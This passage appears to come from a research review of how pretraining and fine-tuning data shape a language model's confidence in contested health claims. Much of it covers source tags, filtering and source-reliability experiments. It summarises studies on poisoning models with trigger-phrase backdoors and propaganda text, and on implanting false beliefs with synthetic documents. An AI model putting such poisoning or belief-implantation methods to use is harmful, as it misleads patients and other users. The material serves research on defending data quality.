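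Alber and colleagues also proposed checking a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The check caught about 92% of harmful statements, and roughly 80% of the statements it flagged were harmful. If harmful statements are rarer in everyday use than they were in the test, a larger proportion of flags will be false alarms. The method works best for settled claims, because a database of established relationships contains little about treatments whose benefit is still uncertain. Checking for contradictions also would not correct the model's confidence about those treatments.

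### Share, number or support ratio

Experiments with false text usually report its share of the whole corpus. But the absolute number of false documents could matter instead, or the support ratio. These quantities often change together, but not always. Take the vaccine claim, with its support ratio of 31%:

| Change to the corpus | False documents | Share of corpus | Support ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
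| Add ten times as much text from the same mix of sources | 11 times as many | Same | 31% |
| Add ten times as much text on other subjects | Same | One eleventh | 31% |
| Remove 90% of documents on both sides | One tenth | About one tenth | 31% |
| Remove 90% of false documents only | One tenth | About one tenth | 4% |

The strongest evidence that the absolute number of documents matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned an unwanted response from nearly the same number of poisoned documents, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. However, the response depended on a trigger phrase that rarely appears in ordinary text, so the clean documents did not contradict what the models learned. A contested claim about vaccines is different because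 thousands of pages contradict it.

A false document can affect a model only if it survives the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how much added text remains after a pretraining dataset is built. In its experiments, training on such text affected the output of both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, even when the text was in natural-looking formats that filters have more trouble catching. Counts of false documents should therefore come from the filtered corpus, not the raw crawl.

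*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how corrupted text affected how well models of four sizes predicted clean text. Sensitivity depended on both model size and how far training had progressed, so a share or number of corrupted documents that looks harmless at one checkpoint might have a different effect later.

Fine-tuning experiments give a rough idea of how many documents it takes to change a model's belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts. The model treated them as true 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the increase came from the first 100 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models typically started to treat a false fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Less plausible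 facts needed more documents.

A filter that removed 90% of Dolma's documents supporting the vaccine claim would leave 4,600, which is within that second range. The filter could still work, because fine-tuning concentrates the false documents in a short period, while pretraining mixes them with trillions of other tokens and, in this case, with many rebuttals. But the overlap suggests that developers shouldn't assume a small remainder is harmless.

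*Believe It or Not* also found that, for the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents kept most of the effect of training. For the least plausible facts, using fewer distinct documents made training less effective. If a model has already learned a health myth, the correction may behave like one of these less plausible facts. Upweighting 20 journal abstracts by repeating them might then work less well than training on many different explanations of the same evidence.

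For contested health claims, the support ratio is probably the most useful of the three quantities because it accounts for rebuttals. Krestnikov's small models favored whichever of two consistent systems was more frequent, as would be expected if the ratio matters. No published run appears to have varied the ratio for a health claim while holding the number of false documents constant.

### Filtering compared with adding good text

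A developer can lower a support ratio by removing false documents or by adding accurate ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Alignment Pretraining*, though they studied how AI systems behave rather than health claims. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept the natural text and added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and made either a harmful or a safe decision. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often it chose the harmful one. The synthetic documents covered only some of these scenarios.

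| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with safe examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding safe examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding safe examples alone. The models also improved on scenarios without matching documents, which shows that they had learned more than a list of answers.

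The advantage persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with safe examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It also did substantially better than the filtered model. Even the model trained on harmful examples behaved better than the unfiltered model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behavior earlier may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, removing every example of a health myth could make it harder to teach a model to reject that myth later.

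Adding the good text only in a short final stage of continued pretraining was nearly as effective as including it throughout. The post-trained model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the text was present throughout. This would make experiments with health text much cheaper, since a developer could start from an existing model. The added text reduced average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

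It is unclear how far the results apply to health. The documents described how AI systems act, and the test had the model act as an AI assistant, so the model may have learned a role. A health claim is about the outside world, and a model could learn to act as a careful assistant without changing its estimate of whether a treatment works. The two-option test also didn't measure calibration.

Many of the added documents showed an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it. A close parallel in health would be a page that states a myth and explains why the evidence contradicts it. A source filter might delete such a page if it came from a blog, while one that searched for the myth's keywords would delete it regardless of source.

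The effect of adding text may also depend on how much text about a claim already exists. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 safe documents for each matching scenario. Under frequency matching, adding that many accurate documents to Dolma would lower the support ratio for magnet therapy from 66% to 10%, because the corpus has only about 500 documents that take a side on it. For vaccines and autism, the ratio would fall only from 31% to 30%. Added text might therefore work best on obscure remedies, unless a model learns more from a clear explanation than from an ordinary page.

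For scientifically open claims, the added documents would also have to convey uncertainty. Thousands of pages saying that probiotics prevent diarrhea in older children, or thousands saying that they don't, would make a model overconfident. Developers could instead generate many different explanations of the low-certainty GRADE rating, including why the plausible range of effects includes no benefit. No published pretraining run appears to have tested whether this would teach a model to express the right amount of doubt.

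## Pretraining runs that tag documents with their source

With source tags, a developer could keep shop pages about probiotics in the training data while marking them as shop pages. Published runs suggest that such tags can make pretraining more efficient and let a prompt steer what the model writes. Most of these runs were evaluated on general question answering. One evaluation scored text about health, but none appears to have measured a model's confidence in a contested health claim.

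### How MeCo works

The best-known method is Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), from Gao and colleagues, which uses text with domain tags for the first 90% of training and untagged text for the last 10%, the cooldown. They left the tags out of the loss because early trials gave slightly worse results when the model also had to predict them. The cooldown continues the same declining learning rate schedule and, in the main experiments, uses text the model has not seen before.

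Gao and colleagues trained a MeCo model and an ordinary model, each with 1.6 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens of web text from the DCLM corpus. They compared these with two other ordinary models, one trained on data that had an extra round of quality filtering and one trained on 240 billion tokens. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
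| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, extra filtering | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 38.5 |

MeCo matched a model trained on 50% more text. Developers have since used tags to train released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training examples began with tags for content type, language, domain and source.

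### Whether the TruthfulQA gain is real

TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, is the closest of the ten tests to contested health claims, so the gain of 3.3 points deserves a closer look. Gao and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per test. If the scores are shares of questions answered correctly, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.352 \times 0.648}{1000} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

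or 2.2 points. The gain is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The extra filtering and the extra tokens each gave 2.6 points, so MeCo's advantage over them is only 0.7 points, far less than the error.

This calculation treats the two models' answers as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller. The MeCo model led at all nine checkpoints from 32 billion tokens onward, by 2.2 to 3.8 points, but those checkpoints come from a single pair of runs, and a second pair could differ. Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of the standard run three times with different text, and the scores ranged from 34.7 to 35.5. All three repeats started from the same partly trained model, so they leave out most of the variation between full runs.

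Results from other models are more informative. The table shows how many points MeCo gained or lost against standard training in each comparison.

| Model and corpus | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | +1.1 | +7.5 |
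| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | +0.8 | +2.2 |

The average score rose every time, which is decent evidence of a small general benefit. TruthfulQA scores rose three times and fell three times, and the two largest models did slightly worse with tags. The gain on C4 is about 3.5 standard errors, which is too large for the choice of questions to explain, but each condition was run only once, so the baseline run could still have scored low by chance.

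A higher TruthfulQA score also doesn't always indicate a better model. Gao and colleagues trained one model on tagged text throughout, with no cooldown. Without a tag in the prompt, it scored 41.0 on TruthfulQA, but its average fell to 50.3, and it scored only 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with the standard model's 64.8. The standard model's TruthfulQA score dropped from 39.1 early in training to 35.2 at the end, even as its scores on the other nine tests rose. A weak model may score higher on TruthfulQA because it hasn't learned common misconceptions well enough to choose them.

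### Grouping documents without rating them

Gao and colleagues tested whether MeCo depends on the model recognizing the names of credible sites. When they replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average was again 56.7, and the TruthfulQA score was 37.9. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave an average of 56.6 and a TruthfulQA score of 38.6, although they carry no information about who published a page. Full web addresses, which do carry that information, gave only 35.6 on TruthfulQA.

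These tags all group similar documents, which helps a model predict a shop's pages as much as a journal's. Without a tag, the model has to infer from the opening words what kind of page it is predicting. When the same tag precedes a thousand product pages, the model can predict the features those pages share from the first word.

The result doesn't rule out that a model also learns something about reliability. If a random string always precedes trial reports, the model could learn to expect careful claims after it. But test scores could rise without this, so the gain can't show that the model learned which sites are reliable. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model gives priority to useful sources or organizes the text better without learning about its quality.

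Small sites are also a problem for domain tags. When Gao and colleagues tagged only the most common 2% of domains and marked the rest "unknown", the gain in average score shrank from 1.0 to 0.6 points, so tagging rarer domains seems to help. The 50 most common domains in DCLM include Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, but no medical journal or health agency. If a supplement shop has only a dozen pages in the corpus, a model can learn very little about how reliable the shop is. A tag for the type of publisher would group many such shops together.

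The best evidence that a tag can make a model prioritize some sources comes from invented data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people. One eighth of the tokens were useful biographies of a fixed group, with each fact appearing 100 times. The other seven eighths were junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so hardly any fact appeared twice. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of about two, even though the model had no advance information about what the token meant.

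Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can detect on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. In their data, however, the useful facts differed from the junk in how often they appeared. Neither group was truer than the other, and the two never contradicted each other. A promise about probiotics that a shop repeats on a thousand pages resembles the useful biographies more than the junk, because it is easy to learn. A domain tag might therefore help the model memorize it.

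### Naming a site in the prompt

Once a model has been trained with tags, a user or developer can put a domain name before a question. Gao and colleagues did this with CommonsenseQA, giving the MeCo model no worked examples. It scored 60.9% with the tag for factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the tag for 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The gap is more than three standard errors, so the tag affected the model's answers.

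With no tag, the model scored 54.7%, so the 4chan tag lowered the score only slightly and the trivia site's tag accounts for most of the gap. One plausible reason is that a trivia site's name signals a quiz, where each question is followed by its correct answer. When the prompt already contained five worked examples, tags chosen to suit each test raised the average by only 0.5 points.

The tags used to prompt the MeCo model were mostly names that the researchers made up, so the model can't have learned those sites' track records. On TruthfulQA, the tag "www.factcheckfun.com" raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5 to 40.1. It also raised the standard model's score from 35.2 to 37.1, although that model had never trained with tags. The wording of the name seems to be enough to raise scores, and a supplement shop can register a domain that sounds like a fact-checker's.

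A closer parallel to disputed health claims is a question to which different sources give different answers. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles tagged with their web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. A model passed if its preference moved to the right answer in both of two countries. All the models in the main comparison received the country in the prompt, so the only difference was whether they had trained with tags:

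| Model size | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Tagging helped a little, but even the larger tagged model failed on three quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest running the same test with publication dates and source types. Dates would suit advice that has changed, such as the CDC's page on autism before and after November 2025.

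Country tags separate answers that are each correct in some country, but the claim that vaccines cause autism is wrong wherever it appears. A model that switched perfectly between a journal's answer and a shop's would repeat the myth whenever a prompt resembled a shop's page. A patient whose prompt names no source needs the journal's answer.

### Health questions without a tag

Few patients will begin a question with a domain name. The model must then guess what kind of text it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses the model's prediction as an average over the possible sources, weighted by that guess:

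$$\Pr(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{s} \Pr(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far},\, s)\;\Pr(s \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here $s$ is the source. The first factor is what each source would write next, and the second is the model's guess about the source. The earlier persona calculation for the vaccine claim is the case with two sources. Tagged documents train a model on the first factor but not the second, because the tag already identifies the source.

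Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages to measure how much training with tags hurts a model when it is used without them. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The tag recorded none, one, three or all five of these choices. Half of the training sentences had a blank tag, so every model also trained without one. The researchers then gave each model the first few symbols of a sentence, with no tag, and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically.

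| Choices recorded in the tag | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-symbol prompts, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. Linear probes on their activations identified the grammar from these prompts no better than chance, while probes on the untagged model did much better. With longer prompts the difference mostly disappeared, and models trained with partial tags did slightly better than the untagged one.

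Higuchi and colleagues also measured calibration, which is rare in this line of work. They found no significant difference in expected calibration error between models trained with and without tags when both were tested without tags. They calculated this error on next-symbol predictions pooled over whole sentences. Average loss was also nearly identical, even though some of these models could not complete a sentence from five symbols. An overall calibration score could similarly miss a failure on short health questions.

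Results on real text fit the pattern. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They left the tag empty for 10% of the text throughout training instead of ending with a cooldown. The model trained with web addresses averaged 46.9% on nine tests with no worked examples in the prompt, and 47.8% with five. The standard model averaged 46.7% in both cases. Their own version of MeCo showed no gain in either case, possibly because the corpus, model and testing software differed from the original.

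The four-word question "Do vaccines cause autism?" contains almost no clues to a source. In the worked example, if the model falls back on the overall mix of documents, it endorses the claim 31% of the time, as an ordinary model would. If it guesses the source poorly, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 64%. A doctor who pastes in a two-page case history provides far more clues than a parent who types one line. The grammar study probably overstates the danger, because its tags specified the rules of each sentence much more completely than a domain name specifies the content of a web page.

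### What the cooldown could keep or erase

During the cooldown, documents from every source appear untagged and in their natural proportions. In a corpus like Dolma, the last tenth of training would include about 4,600 documents that link vaccines to autism and 10,000 that reject the link. Under frequency matching, the model minimizes its loss on this text by endorsing the link 31% of the time. Even if tagged training had taught the model to answer like a credible source by default, the cooldown would tend to erase that habit.

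The model should retain what it learned about each source through the cooldown, because training on untagged text does little to change its predictions of what follows a journal's domain. The trivia-site experiment also shows that tags still steer a model after the cooldown. The knowledge needed for a better answer would therefore probably survive, but the model would not necessarily use it to answer a patient's untagged question.

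A developer could change this by choosing the cooldown text. If that text came only from credible sources, the model would learn to expect careful claims in untagged text. The predictions below use the earlier split of the vaccine documents and assume that the model fully adapts to the last stage.

| Last stage of training | After a credible tag | After a low-credibility tag | With no tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
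| More tagged text | 10% | 64% | Unpredictable |
| Untagged text from all sources | 10% | 64% | 31% |
| Untagged text from credible sources | 10% | 64% | 10% |

The last row describes a filter applied only during the cooldown at the end of pretraining, so the model would still have learned what shops claim and could recognize those claims in a user's question. The model would also learn errors from the sources the filter keeps, which is the main weakness of filtering all of pretraining too. For example, a cooldown on agency pages from March 2020 would have taught the model to deny airborne spread of COVID-19 by default.

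No published run appears to have tested this. Gao and colleagues varied only the length of the cooldown. When it took up 10%, 20% and 30% of training, the average score was 56.7, 56.8 and 56.2, and the TruthfulQA score was 38.5, 39.0 and 39.2. The TruthfulQA gain persisted with a longer cooldown, but differences this small are well within sampling error.

The software could also add a credible tag to every conversation without showing it to the user. However, a tag in ordinary text is easy to imitate, and the user's wording can still affect the answer. *Steerable by Design* instead feeds the signal through a separate part of the model, which affects how the model processes the text but can't be altered by it. Either method would have to survive post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not study. Instruction tuning normally uses untagged examples, so it could act as a second cooldown.

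### The one run that scored health text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also had their models continue 50 health and medical prompts, such as "Common causes of balance problems in older people include". GPT-4o rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The table shows average ratings for models trained with three kinds of tag.

| Tag | No tag in the prompt | Tag in the prompt | Tag amplified |
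| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| medicalxpress.com, a medical news site | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Health topic, knowledge article | 8.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Educational quality score of 5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

Adding the tag to the prompt made little difference. The standard model's ratings without any tag ranged from 7.8 to 8.4 across the three comparisons, although nothing about the model had changed, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Amplifying the tag had a larger effect. This method computes the model's raw scores for each possible next token (logits) with and without the tag, then exaggerates the difference:

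$$\ell = \ell_{\text{no tag}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{tag}} - \ell_{\text{no tag}})$$

The researchers used $\gamma = 1.5$, where $\gamma = 1$ would be the same as adding the tag. They warn that the resulting probabilities no longer accurately represent the model's uncertainty. For the vaccine claim, treated as a choice between two answers, amplification would turn probabilities of 31% without a tag and 10% with one into about 5%. This is an improvement because the claim is false. But if the corpus as a whole endorsed a scientifically open claim 80% of the time and credible sources endorsed it 60% of the time, the amplified probability would be about 48%, which is lower than the credible sources' rate.

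The ratings also combine correctness with three other qualities, and the published GPT-4o comments praise answers for being technical and comprehensive. A medical tag can add technical detail without adding accuracy. When the researchers amplified the medicalxpress.com tag on the prompt "Paris is known for", the model credited the city with the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto.

### Tags that grade quality or credibility

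The closest tests of tagging documents with a credibility score use FineWeb-Edu's educational scores, which do not measure accuracy. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same setup as *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and compared scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 with finer scores on a scale from 25 to 50.

| Tag before each document | Average of nine tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% |
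| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

The model with fine scores needed only about 60 billion tokens to match the standard model at 100 billion, while rounded scores gave no speedup. Blank tokens, which carried no information, produced more than half the gain that fine scores did. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that in the model with blank tokens, documents of different quality produced different patterns of attention to those tokens. So a model can pick up on some aspects of quality without labels, if it has somewhere to store them. The result concerns how well a page is written and explained more than whether its claims are true.

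A credibility tag for health claims may need fewer than 26 levels. These experiments measured how quickly models improved at general tests, whereas a health tag would have to separate claims. In the vaccine example, a two-level tag separates documents that endorse the claim 10% of the time from those that endorse it 64% of the time. More levels would leave fewer documents in each group, which could be a problem for an obscure treatment with only a few hundred pages.

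Medicine already has scales that could supply such tags. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) lists scores for medical papers by publication type, with 1 for guidelines and meta-analyses, 0.8 for systematic reviews, 0.5 for randomized trials and 0 for case reports. It also scores their age and citation counts, and filters out retracted papers and preprints. Unlike a domain name, a tag built from these scores would distinguish a guideline from a single trial in the same journal. It would not cover shops, blogs or forums, where most of the false claims are.

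No published pretraining run appears to have tagged documents by source credibility or tested whether source tags change a model's answers to contested health claims. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, mentions pretraining with tags as a possible direction. Researchers have tried reliability labels in fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) labels the documents in a prompt as high, medium or low in credibility, though it bases at least some of those labels on how well a document matches the question. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) uses tags that a model could learn to associate with reliable text.

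## Fine-tuning experiments on learning whom to trust

Source tags can help with a disputed claim only if a model learns to give some sources more weight than others. Fine-tuning experiments use invented facts to test whether a model learns more from a source's new statements once that source has proved reliable. Only one of the studies below trained models specifically on health claims, and none measured calibration.

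### Random tags and famous people

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases. Separate training examples, called definitions, each linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that initially had no meaning to the model.

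Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable one is "zxcvbn". In the first stage, the model trains on the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and on questions about xyz whose answers fit Cleopatra, such as one saying xyz was a queen. It also trains on "zxcvbn abc Socrates" and on questions about abc whose answers don't fit Socrates, such as one placing abc in the United Kingdom. Each tag introduces 1,000 people, with five training questions about each. To predict the answers well, the model should use the "qwerty" definitions and ignore the others.

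In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "zxcvbn qwe Curie". This stage has no questions that would reward the model for treating the tags "qwerty" and "zxcvbn" differently. The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did. If the model answers "scientist" both times, it has internalized both definitions, meaning it treats them as true when answering related questions.

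Over 20 runs with different random tags, aliases and groups of people, the model internalized definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the other tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so better memorization does not explain the difference. Ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

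The difference was larger in a more direct test, in which the researchers asked the model for the name of the person behind an alias. The model again did better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one, but it did better still with a third tag that had not appeared in the first stage. The researchers could not explain this, though the reliable tag did best when they merged the two stages into one. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. If pretraining on web text worked the same way, a model might accept claims from a new supplement shop more readily than claims from a journal with a long record.

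### When the effect is stronger

The researchers also varied how reliably each tag indicated whether a definition was correct. Uninformative tags made no difference, but as the tags became more informative, the model increasingly favored definitions with the more reliable tag. At 95% reliability, it internalized wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more than correct definitions with the usually unreliable one, even though the training questions about each alias showed which were correct. In cases like the CDC's rewritten autism page, a model could likewise give a publisher's good record more weight than the text that contradicts its latest claim.

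The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. One reason is that the test requires knowledge of the famous people, and small models have less of it. But the effect can occur without web knowledge. The researchers found a weak version in a tiny language model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles, and they reproduced the effect in an image classifier.

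The effect weakened as the batch size, the number of examples processed before each update to the model, increased. With batches of about 16,000 examples, essentially the whole dataset, the effect disappeared, but the model also became worse at the task overall. Pretraining batches often contain thousands of documents but are a tiny fraction of the corpus, so it's unclear what this result implies for pretraining.

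On direct questions about names, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. This is probably partly because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Web pages state the same claim in different orders, so a source's record might affect what a model learns from some sentences but not others.

### How a tag could change what a model learns

One proposed mechanism concerns the direction of training updates. Let $\nabla L(d)$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the model's parameters change. In plain gradient descent, one update on the definition moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(d)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss on a related question $q$ then changes by approximately

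$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(d)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer, but if they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without changing its answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these angles for definitions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, as the mechanism predicts.

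The reason the alignment develops is less clear. Training with small batches is thought to favor parameters for which different examples produce similar gradients, which would fit the batch-size result. But large batches also reduced accuracy in general, which makes that result hard to interpret.

Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. To check for this, the researchers trained linear probes on activations recorded while the model read a question. With the standard word order, the probes could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. This is evidence against the idea that the model recalls the tag and then uses or ignores the definition accordingly. It also suggests that a source's track record can affect what a model learns even if its activations no longer show where the information came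 from.

### Two invented news sources

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested how a model chooses between two sources that contradict each other. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two. The reliability of TechNews was the share of these 40 chatbots for which its description matched the unsourced ones.

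The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the two conflicting reports. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which source to follow. The 60% in the last row may be due to chance, or the model may have given a technology publication more weight on the subject of chatbots.

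The 75% row matters most for calibration. TechNews was right three times out of four, so a well-calibrated model should be 75% confident in its reports. The model repeated them 92% of the time. Its internal probabilities could still have been well calibrated if the software always picked the more likely answer, but the experiment did not measure them. A patient who sees only the answers would get the source's errors stated as readily as its correct claims.

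The test also measured only recall. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act as the chatbots described by the more reliable source, early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as a search for the best explanation, with the source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the rest of the training data. Reliability here means agreement with other text, which may itself be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could teach a model to trust the wrong sources.

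### Documents that carry a warning

In *Believe It or Not*, plainly stating that a document was false mostly failed to make the model distrust it, which is surprising if models can learn from a meaningless string that a source is unreliable. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that assumed a false fact, normally 40,000 per fact. Some facts were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were more plausible, such as a false account in which the ALS drug Relyvrio impressed in trials and won unanimous approval.

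In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. More conspicuous wording, such as calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help either. Yet when the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notices.

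The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference. Belief was about the same whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none. However, all the documents supported the same claim, so the model was never trained on a disagreement between a credible source and a doubtful one.

In the same study's main experiments, each document began with a neutral tag that the researchers left out of the loss, as Gao and colleagues did with domain names in MeCo. The tag made models less likely to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but when a question concerned the fact, their belief in it was not much weaker. A domain tag could similarly make a model less likely to volunteer a shop's claim about probiotics without changing its answer to a parent who asks about them.

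One kind of framing did keep the model from treating false claims as true. The researchers trained it on chats whose instructions listed the claims and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked only partly when they put it at the top of documents, the format used in pretraining.

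### Later tests of labels and warnings

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same weakness in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The training documents contained false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Notices before and after the text labeled the claims untrue. Penman then counted how often the model's answers treated the claims as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
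| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without notices, with Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Goggles is a set of small networks that change a model's training updates. To build it, Penman had a copy of the model answer questions after being told that the documents were fictional. He then trained Goggles to steer ordinary fine-tuning toward those answers. Once trained, Goggles worked on new documents without any notice in the text.

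A second version taught the model that the claims came from a safety test by the research group Redwood Research. Models trained this way also rejected the claims, and they named the source in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist claim, 10% of those that rejected the Sheeran claim, and none of the answers to unrelated questions. A health model would need a similar ability to remember that a promise about probiotics came from a shop. But Penman tested Goggles only on small add-on modules for one model with 8 billion parameters, not on pretraining.

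### Why a tag can work where a warning fails

The most likely explanation is that the random tags helped the model predict other training text, while the notices did not. In the experiment on famous people, a model that used the unreliable definitions would give wrong answers to thousands of training questions, which would raise its loss. A notice at the top of a false document does not have this effect. The model still has to predict the document's text, and expecting the false claim lowers its loss.

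From such training, the model could learn either that the claim is true or that the claim appears in documents marked as false. The loss doesn't favor either lesson, because the data contains no example of how to answer when the notice is absent. Penman cites work by Mayne and colleagues, who found that models can reach a state that takes the notices into account but tend to leave it as fine-tuning continues. Goggles fits this explanation because it was trained on the missing examples of answers that take the notice into account.

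A small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues also supports this. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model internalized the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as where the person lived. The ordinary meaning of "not" had less effect than a random tag whose reliability the model had learned.

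A model probably needs many different examples to learn what a tag means. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a model on documents, each preceded by a tag stating a fact that the document assumed. When the researchers put a new false fact in the tag, the original model acted on the fact without citing the tag 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The tag was present during the test, so the result shows that a model can learn how to use a tag, but it does not show that the tag changed what the model learned from the documents.

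Prompting differs from fine-tuning because a model can follow a label in the text it is given. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models preferred information from institutions to information from individuals, although repeating the less credible information could reverse the preference. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly by training a model on thousands of labeled falsehoods, adding correct answers for some of them, and checking whether it then rejects the rest.

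### How websites differ from random tags

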